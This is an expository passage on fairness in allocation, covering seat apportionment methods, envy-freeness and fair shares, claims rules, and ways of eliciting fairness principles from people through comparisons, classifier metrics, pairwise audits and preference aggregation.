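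Checking the states in pairs does not reveal this shortfall. The large state and any one of the small states hold 21 seats between them, and their exact shares of those seats are 19.46 and 1.54. They actually hold 19 and 2, so each is within one seat of its share. The shortfall appears only when we compare the large state's seats with its share of the whole country's population, because rounding favoured three small states and all their gains came from the large state.

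A better pairwise test would not help, because all the workable tests lead to uniform methods, and Balinski and Young prove that no uniform method that treats states alike always stays within one seat of the exact shares. Their proof uses two of Huntington's five methods, Jefferson's and Adams's. Jefferson's method works like Webster's but rounds every quotient down, and it is the only uniform method that never gives a state less than its exact share rounded down. Adams's method rounds every quotient up, and it is the only one that never gives a state more than its exact share rounded up. A uniform method that respected both limits would have to be both Jefferson's and Adams's, which is impossible because the two can give different results. In the ten-seat example, Jefferson's gives 1, 7 and 2 seats, while Adams's gives 2, 6 and 2.

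Balinski and Young conclude that keeping every state within one seat of its exact share may be the wrong goal. Raising the large state to 20 seats would mean taking one from a small state, which would double the small state's number of people per seat from 800 to 1,600. The large state's figure would improve only from 1,063 to 1,010. A voter in the large state could still object that a share of 20.2 seats should never become 19. Anyone who accepts that objection has to give up the idea that a division that is fair for the whole country is also fair for each pair of states.

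### Envy and fair shares

In the examples so far, a seat or a unit of money was worth the same to everyone. When people value goods differently, two common fairness standards behave in opposite ways. A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers someone else's bundle of goods to their own. It satisfies the *fair-share guarantee* if each of $n$ people finds their bundle at least as good as $1/n$ of everything.

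Envy-freeness can be checked by comparing two people at a time. If nobody in a group envies anyone else in it, the same is true of any smaller group drawn from it, and if no pair contains envy, neither does the whole group. Thomson therefore finds that envy-freeness satisfies both consistency and its converse, while the fair-share guarantee satisfies neither.

Suppose a, b and c each get one bundle. Each person's values add up across the bundles and total 100.

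| | a's bundle | b's bundle | c's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Value to b | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Value to c | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Everyone values their own share at more than a third of the total, so the guarantee holds for the group. If c leaves with a bundle that is worthless to a, the goods left with a and b are still worth 100 to a. With three people, a's share of 40 was enough, but the guarantee now requires 50.

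When values add up in this way, having at least half of what a pair holds is the same as not envying the other person. Requiring fair shares within every pair therefore produces envy-freeness, which is stricter than the original guarantee.

Fair shares within every pair may not produce a fair share in the group when the value of a bundle isn't the sum of the values of its items. Suppose three people divide eight slices of bread and eight of cheese. Person a wants sandwiches made of one slice of each, b wants only bread, and c wants only cheese. Person a gets two slices of each, b gets the other six slices of bread, and c gets the other six of cheese. Half of what a and b hold together would be four slices of bread and one of cheese, enough for one sandwich, so a is better off with the two they have. The same is true for a and c, and b and c would each lose from an even split with anyone.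 Each person therefore has a fair share within every pair, and nobody envies anybody. But a third of all the food would make more than two and a half sandwiches, so person a has less than a fair share in the group.

### What the two-person case has to state

The pair checks succeed because they include a number that depends on everyone else. When the claimants with 100 and 200 test the Talmud division, they know they have 125 between them. That total reflects the size of the estate and what the third claimant took. In Young's formula, the pair need no other information about the rest of the group to work out their own shares. In an envy check, too, each person looks at everything the other person holds.

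A local comparison leaves such totals out. In the four-rule example, a two-person problem in the economists' sense would specify that a and b share two goods, and an egalitarian would give them one each. Consistency lets a designer ignore *people* who are not in the question, much as person separability does for rankings, but it does not let the designer ignore other *cases*, as case separability does.

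In claims problems, *endowment additivity* is a close counterpart to case separability. Suppose the estate arrives in instalments and a court divides each one using the original claims, ignoring earlier payments. Endowment additivity requires the payments to add up to what the rule would have given if all the money had arrived at once. The Talmud rule violates this requirement, because it would split each of two instalments of 100 equally, giving every creditor a total of 66.7 instead of 50, 75 and 75. Constrained equal awards satisfies it for an estate of 200, but after four instalments of 100 the smallest claimant would have 133.3, more than their whole claim.

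Thomson reports that only the proportional rule satisfies endowment additivity, which requires dividing each instalment without regard to earlier payments. Consistency, which requires ignoring other people's shares, is a far weaker condition because infinitely many rules satisfy it. Even the proportional rule satisfies endowment additivity only because the court can split each instalment, whereas one kidney cannot be split between two patients in proportion to their claims.

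With seats, which cannot be split either, Webster's method can proceed one seat at a time. It gives the next seat to the state with the highest value of

$$\frac{p}{a + \tfrac12},$$

where $p$ is the state's population and $a$ is the number of seats it already has. Balinski and Young argue in their 1977 paper that these two facts about each state are the only relevant ones when two states compete for a seat. For the states with 1,400 and 6,380 people, the first two seats go to the larger state, the third to the smaller, and the next five to the larger, which makes 1 and 7.

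The third seat goes to the smaller state because the larger one already has two. If a question gives the populations but not the seats already held, a supporter of Webster's method can't tell which seat is the third. Choosing the larger state every time would give it all eight seats.

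## Questions that can reveal fairness principles

A supporter of Webster's method can say which state should get the next seat if the question includes how many seats each state already holds. Questions about patients or donations can also include what has already been allocated. Designers can also ask about something larger than a single case, such as a distribution, a whole rule, a pair of matching cases or the principle itself.

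### Stating the background rule

The respondent who gives egalitarianism a weight of 0.9 and helping family a weight of 0.1 (the relative is $a$) answers like someone who cares only about family if the question about $x_1$ says nothing about $x_2$. Flanigan and Si do not work through the version where the question also says who gets the good in $x_2$, but their formulas cover it.

If b gets the other good, choosing a raises the egalitarian utility by 1 and the family utility by ½, so the balance of evidence for a is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. If a gets the other good, choosing a lowers the egalitarian utility by 1 and still raises the family utility by ½, which gives −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85.

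| What the question says about $x_2$ | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Family only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (respondent averages) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| b gets the good | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| a gets the good | −0.85 | 0.5 |

When the question fixes the background, every background rule that fits it gives the same gain. The erasure theorem then no longer applies, because it requires the gains for and against a to balance across the background rules. It also no longer matters whether the respondent averages the gains or looks at the largest one.

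The two answers together determine the weights. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the curve is logistic. The respondent picks $a$ about 87 per cent of the time when $b$ gets the other good, and about 15 per cent of the time when $a$ does. The log-odds are 1.9 and −1.7. Their sum is $\beta$ times the family weight, or 0.2, and half their difference is $\beta$ times the egalitarian weight, or 1.8. Since the weights add up to 1, $\beta$ is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2, and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The designer has to keep each person's two answers together, as with the two comparisons per person that reveal how divided a population is.

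A very consistent respondent's answers reveal less. With $\beta = 40$, this person would always pick a in the first version and b in the second, so the designer could not estimate the log-odds. The switch shows only that family has less than two-thirds of the weight. Two-thirds also happens to be the point at which aa becomes the best rule, so the designer still knows to choose ab or ba.

"I can't choose" also becomes more useful when respondents know who gets the other good. Suppose, as in the earlier simulations, that people feel torn when one side leads by less than a quarter of the total evidence. A respondent who is told that a gets the other good will then feel torn if their family weight is between about 0.55 and 0.77. Without that background, a respondent with no interest in equality could give the same answer.

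These questions cannot distinguish egalitarianism from proportionality with equal targets, because both principles rank the four rules identically. Distinguishing them requires goods of unequal value. Suppose a has received two small goods worth 1 each, b has received one large good worth 3, and the next good is worth 1 to either of them. An egalitarian would give it to a, who has benefited less so far, while someone who wants a and b to receive the same number of goods would give it to b.

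With twenty cases, a full description of the background would have to specify the outcomes of the other nineteen, which is more than anyone would read. The designer has to state totals instead, such as eight of the other goods for a and eleven for b. The right totals depend on the principle. An egalitarian needs to know each person's benefits, a supporter of proportionality needs to know each group's share, and a supporter of equal treatment needs to know what happened in the matching case. Mentioning totals may also suggest to respondents that totals should matter. The designer could check for this by adding an irrelevant total, such as how many deliveries each recipient got on a Tuesday, and seeing whether it also affects the answers.

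The food-donation study by Lee and colleagues included some of the background in its questions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) lists eight features for the study's models. Six are travel time, the organisation's size, local access to food, median income, the poverty rate and whether the donation is of a common type. The other two make up the donation history described earlier. If each recent donation lowers an organisation's score, an ordinary score model will spread the food around. But neither history feature gives the total for a group, such as all the organisations in poor neighbourhoods, so respondents could not apply proportionality between neighbourhoods.

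Recipients' histories also don't show what each will be able to use later. Suppose a and b have received nothing so far, either could use today's good, and only a will be able to use tomorrow's. An egalitarian who knew this would give today's good to b, but a and b look the same if we consider only their histories.

### Comparing distributions

A designer can skip the cases altogether and ask which of two distributions is better. Pardeshi and colleagues study how much a learner can infer from such answers. They assume that the respondent ranks lists of benefits by a *power mean*,

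$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s benefit, which must be positive, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The number $p$ captures the respondent's attitude to inequality. At $p = 1$ the formula is a weighted average. At $p = 0$ it becomes a weighted product, known as Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest benefit, which is what egalitarianism goes by.

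A few well-chosen pairs can narrow $p$ down. With equal weights, the distributions (4, 1) and (2, 2) tie at $p = 0$, so someone who prefers (2, 2) has a $p$ below zero. If the same person prefers (9, 1) to (2, 2), their $p$ is above about −0.74.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, $d$, if the weights are known. If the weights must be learned too, the number grows in proportion to $d \log d$. Wrong answers multiply the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of answers that are wrong. This factor is about 1.6 when a tenth of the answers are wrong and 25 when four-tenths are wrong.

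These results describe how the number of comparisons needed grows, but they don't indicate how many a survey needs. For 18 people with known weights, the bound requires about four million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a prediction error within ten percentage points of the best possible, though a learner should need far fewer in practice.

Pardeshi and colleagues used the benefit functions that Lee and colleagues had fitted for 18 people involved in the food charity. They chose a value of $p$ and a set of weights, simulated noisy comparisons instead of collecting them from people, and checked whether an algorithm could recover both. With more comparisons and less noise, the learned weights came closer to the true ones. The learned $p$ varied more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changes in $p$ affect the fit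 less when $p$ is negative. Because egalitarian views correspond to negative values, the designer would have trouble saying how egalitarian a respondent is, but might still choose well between similar options.

Each option in the experiments was also a single donation, so the learned function would judge fairness one donation at a time. It could always pick the organisation that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, and still override the same person every week. To capture fairness across cases, the lists must contain totals for the whole rule. In the four-rule example, these are (1, 0) for aa, (½, ½) for ab and ba, and (0, 1) for bb. With equal weights, any respondent whose $p$ is below 1 then ranks ab and ba highest.

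Somebody also has to know everyone's benefits in advance and put them on a common scale, which Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do accurately. The family leaves out some principles. A power mean never falls when one person gains and nobody loses, but under proportionality, giving a group an extra good can move the distribution further from its target. Equal treatment does not rank distributions, so questions about distributions cannot reveal it.

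### Comparing whole rules

There are far more possible rules than cases. With $n$ cases and two permitted outputs for each, there are $2^n$ rules, so twenty cases give about 550 billion pairs of rules. Researchers therefore describe each rule by a few summary figures and ask people to compare those.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, do this for classifiers, which are rules that sort people into classes such as "will repay the loan" and "will default". A respondent sees how often each of two classifiers makes each kind of error in each group, and says which classifier is better. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the respondent is trying to minimise a cost. With two groups, it is

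$$(1-\lambda)\sum_k a_k\,r_k \;+\; \lambda\sum_k b_k\,\big|r_k^{(1)} - r_k^{(2)}\big|,$$

where $r_k$ is the overall rate of error $k$, and $r_k^{(1)}$ and $r_k^{(2)}$ are the rates in the two groups. The $a_k$ measure how bad each error is, the $b_k$ measure how bad it is for the groups to differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two concerns.

The absolute values cause the difficulty, because their slopes change sign where the two groups' rates cross. Hiranandani and colleagues choose questions that avoid this problem. They begin with classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups, so the second sum is zero and the answers reveal only the $a_k$. Next they fix one group's rates as if the classifier gave everyone in that group the same label, so the sign of every gap is known in advance and the answers reveal the $b_k$. A final search finds $\lambda$.

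The formula covers several well-known fairness measures. It can also represent a respondent who cares only about the worse-served group, if there is a single kind of error and two groups that are equally common among the people who could suffer it. The error rate in the worse-served group then equals the overall rate plus half the gap between the groups, so this respondent fits the formula with $\lambda = ⅓$. The formula can't represent this respondent when there are three or more groups, because no combination of the overall rate and the pairwise gaps always equals the highest rate.

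The numbers chosen for a question also matter, because the same change can narrow a gap when measured as a difference but widen it when measured as a ratio, as happened in Huntington's test for apportioning seats.

Learning a fairness principle from whole-rule questions can take many questions. Hiranandani and colleagues' formulas imply about 550 for two classes and two groups, and nearly 68,000 for five classes and five groups, at the precision used in their tests and with a search that halves the range at each step. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person realistic and hundreds burdensome. A coarser search would require fewer questions, but a realistic survey could probably handle only the simplest version.

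Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents, with 100 random cost formulas for each number of classes and groups from two to five. The method closely recovered the formulas. On four real data sets, the learned formulas ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true ones did, while standard measures such as accuracy did worse.

People have tried a simpler version. An appendix to *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary study with ten participants. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, report a study of the same size. Their participants compared pairs of cancer tests, shown as flow charts and bar charts of what would happen to 100 patients. After about 20 questions, the software had estimated one weight for correctly identified cancers and another for correctly cleared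 patients. The researchers then used 15 random questions to check whether these weights predicted the participants' answers.

They did so 73 per cent of the time for one participant and at least 87 per cent of the time for the other nine. The participants' weights varied widely. One person's answers implied that correctly identifying a cancer mattered 1.8 times as much as correctly clearing a patient, while two others' answers implied that it mattered about 31 times as much. Everyone knew that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues did not compare their method with another, and their participants were all in their twenties and highly educated. Still, the study suggests that people can compare the overall results of two rules even if they cannot put a number on their priorities. It did not divide patients into groups,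 so whether people could also weigh a gap between groups in this format remains untested.

### Asking whether two cases should match

Questions about equal treatment need to cover two cases at once. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) describes a method in which a stakeholder sees two people and says whether the second should be treated at least as well as the first. Someone who says yes in both directions wants the two treated alike. The learning algorithm uses the answers as constraints and looks for the classifier, or random mixture of classifiers, that makes the fewest errors while roughly satisfying them.

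This can settle a choice that local comparisons leave open. In the earlier example, the good goes to a or b in one case, and to a′ or b in the other. A respondent might give equal treatment a weight of 0.9 and helping a, who is a relative, a weight of 0.1. Asked about each case separately, the respondent leans towards a in the first but picks at random in the second, because a is not involved and equal treatment favours neither option. From these answers, the learner cannot choose between aa′, which the respondent values at 0.95, and ab, which they value at 0.05. Asking one more question, whether a and a′ should get the same result against b, is enough to decide on aa′.

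Answers like this supply $C$, the list of matching cases in the formula for equal treatment, so the designer doesn't have to write it. The number of questions is again a problem. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, so stakeholders can judge only a sample. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how many extra errors someone would accept for equal treatment. The designer settles that by deciding how strictly to apply the constraints.

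Testers can use the same format on a language model by sending two prompts that differ only in, say, the political party mentioned, and checking whether the replies are equally helpful. The dictionary $\eta$ is difficult to specify here, because two good replies about different parties will not be word-for-word translations of each other. This kind of test shows whether the model satisfies equal treatment, but it doesn't show whether users want it to.

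The same limit applies to a recent way of auditing classifiers with pairwise data. *Separation*, also called equalized odds, requires a classifier to be equally accurate in each group, both for people who belong in the positive class and for people who do not. Checking this normally requires every person's true label. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) replaces those labels with comparisons, such as which of two defendants is more likely to reoffend. It then measures how often the classifier orders each pair correctly, and requires the same success rate whichever groups the two people come from.

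For a classifier with two classes, the audit works because the success rate is a product. To order a pair correctly, the classifier has to accept the person who belongs in the positive class and reject the one who does not. Suppose it accepts 80 per cent of the right people in both groups, but rejects 64 per cent of the others in group 1 and only 56 per cent in group 0. Pairs whose second member comes from group 1 have a success rate of 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.512. If the second member comes from group 0, the rate is 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.448, so the comparisons expose the gap. Xi and colleagues prove that the four rates are equal exactly when separation holds. (The proof needs the accuracies to be above zero, since a product of zero would hide any difference in the other factor.)

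The audit needs about twice as many pairs as it would labels, because in half the pairs both people belong to the same class and the comparison is useless. In simulations of the classifier just described, the audit detected the violation 48 per cent of the time with 1,000 labels and 50 per cent with 2,000 pairs. The two methods differed more on real data. For age in a German credit data set, the audit detected a violation in 84 per cent of runs with labels and 68 per cent with pairs. Xi and colleagues also tested estimates of how much work software tasks would take, which are numbers rather than classes. A treatment that halved the usual measure of unfairness barely changed the comparative one. They suggest that there may have been little bias to remove, or that the equivalence fails for numerical predictions.

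So pairwise labels can support an audit of group fairness, at least with two classes. But these comparisons are about facts, and Xi and colleagues generated them from existing labels without asking human judges. The auditor has already chosen the fairness principle, and the data don't depend on whether anyone agrees with it.

### Asking for the principle in words

If people can explain what they want, a designer could simply ask them. Flanigan and Si propose *priority-aware learning*, in which respondents first describe in their own words how the rule should and should not behave. The learner turns each description into a utility function, then estimates the weight of each priority from respondents' answers to comparison questions. Respondents also explain these answers, which may reveal a further priority. If so, the learner reinterprets the earlier answers with that priority included.

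Once the formulas are known, the weights are fairly easy to find. The learner can calculate how strongly each priority favours each output in a question, so every answer, including "I can't choose", limits the possible weights.

A learner who knows the formula still cannot recover a principle that local comparisons erase, such as egalitarianism in the four-rule example. Flanigan and Si therefore limit the proposal to weights that the data can identify, and say that learners need richer questions when priorities are perfectly inseparable. One way to make a question richer is to state the background. The two methods work well together because the formula shows which totals the question has to mention.

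The greater risk is that the designer mistranslates the principle. Suppose a respondent says that a and b should do equally well, and the designer codes this as equal numbers of goods. Suppose also that a values the first good at 3 and the second at 1, while b values the first at 1 and the second at 3. Rules ab and ba both give each person one good, so they are equally good under the coded principle. But each person gets a benefit of 3 under ab and only 1 under ba. The respondent meant equal benefits, not equal numbers of goods, and would strongly object to ba.

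Flanigan and Si accept that translation will be imprecise and people may not have an exact formula in mind. They argue that a rough version of a person's real priorities is still better than a precise model that cannot represent them. They would have the learner keep several candidate formulas and ask a further question when the choice between them affects the rule. In this example, asking whether ab is better than ba would be enough. They also expect people to mention their most important priorities first, so a short list might cover most of the weight.

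That is plausible, but Flanigan and Si have not tested the method on people, and someone might leave out a principle because it seems too obvious to mention. It is somewhat encouraging that the shelter director in the food-donation study chose his own scoring rule over the fitted model.

### Imposing fairness as a constraint

A designer can also leave the scores from local comparisons unchanged and restrict which rules the system may choose. In the four-rule example, the designer might require that each recipient get at least one good. The respondent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then gets ab or ba, which is what that person wants most. A respondent with a weight of 0.8 on family gets the same result, but would have preferred aa, by 0.80 to 0.60. Local comparisons cannot distinguish these two people, so the designer cannot use the comparisons to determine whether the constraint serves the person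 who answered.

Someone else must therefore choose it, which is often appropriate. A ban on racial discrimination does not depend on whether survey participants care about discrimination, and a hospital may owe duties to patients who never took part. The objection is stronger when the designer has promised participants a say in the rule. If participants decide which of two patients ranks higher and the designer decides how much each group receives overall, the designer has kept the decision that matters more to most patients.

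Participants could choose the objectives themselves. Flanigan and Si describe 2024 work on designing objectives for dividing resources by Shirali and colleagues, who were similarly concerned that standard numerical utilities cannot express an aversion to inequality. Each person asks for a weighted combination of several objectives, and the researchers study how well off people are when the system pursues a combined version of these requests. This method lets people express their preferences about fairness principles directly, but it assumes that they can state their weights, which participants in the cancer study could not do with confidence.

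Combining the participants' wishes raises another fairness problem. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, consider people who each have their own list of weights for scoring items such as patients. The collective rule uses a single list of weights to rank each new batch. They require proportionality among the people consulted, not among the recipients. If a type of voter makes up 40 per cent of the population, the rule should agree with that type on at least 40 per cent of pairs of items in the long run.

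Averaging the weights, which is the usual method, can fail this completely. Suppose 60 per cent of people want older patients first, 40 per cent want younger patients first, and nobody cares about anything else. The average favours older patients, so the minority loses every comparison. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each list of weights as a direction and use the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone else's. If items are spread evenly in all directions, two lists of weights that are an angle $\theta$ apart agree on a share $1 - \theta/\pi$ of pairs. In this example, the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority and 108 degrees from the minority, so it agrees with them on exactly 60 and 40 per cent of pairs. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption about items, the angular mean agrees with every type on a share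 of pairs at least as large as that type's share of the population.

The way the rule achieves this is less appealing. With two features, say age and distance from the hospital, a direction 72 degrees from "older first" has a weight of 0.31 on age and 0.95 on distance, although nobody in the example cares about distance. The rule satisfies both sides largely by ranking patients by distance, which matches each side's preferences half the time by chance. Ranking the nearest patients first would do just as well as ranking the furthest first. A group whose preferences match the rule's choices in proportion to its size may therefore not have a proportional influence on those choices.

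Such sharp opposition may be rare. Baharav and colleagues tested five methods on the fitted preferences of 404 people from the kidney studies, 19 from the food-donation study and 137 from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. People's weights were similar enough that every method gave everyone many times their share. The methods differed only after the researchers reduced each data set to the two features that produced the most varied disagreement. In the kidney data, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times their share under ordinary averaging and 3.3 times under the angular mean.

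A method called Proportional Sequential Borda did far better, at 76 times the share. It builds each ranking one place at a time, and after each choice it reduces the influence of the people who got what they wanted, which no fixed set of scores can do.

The angular mean also depends on the weights the designer learned for each person beforehand. If those weights came from local comparisons, they may already omit a person's egalitarianism or misrepresent it as a preference for one kind of recipient. Giving every participant a proportional say would then give these errors a proportional influence on the result.
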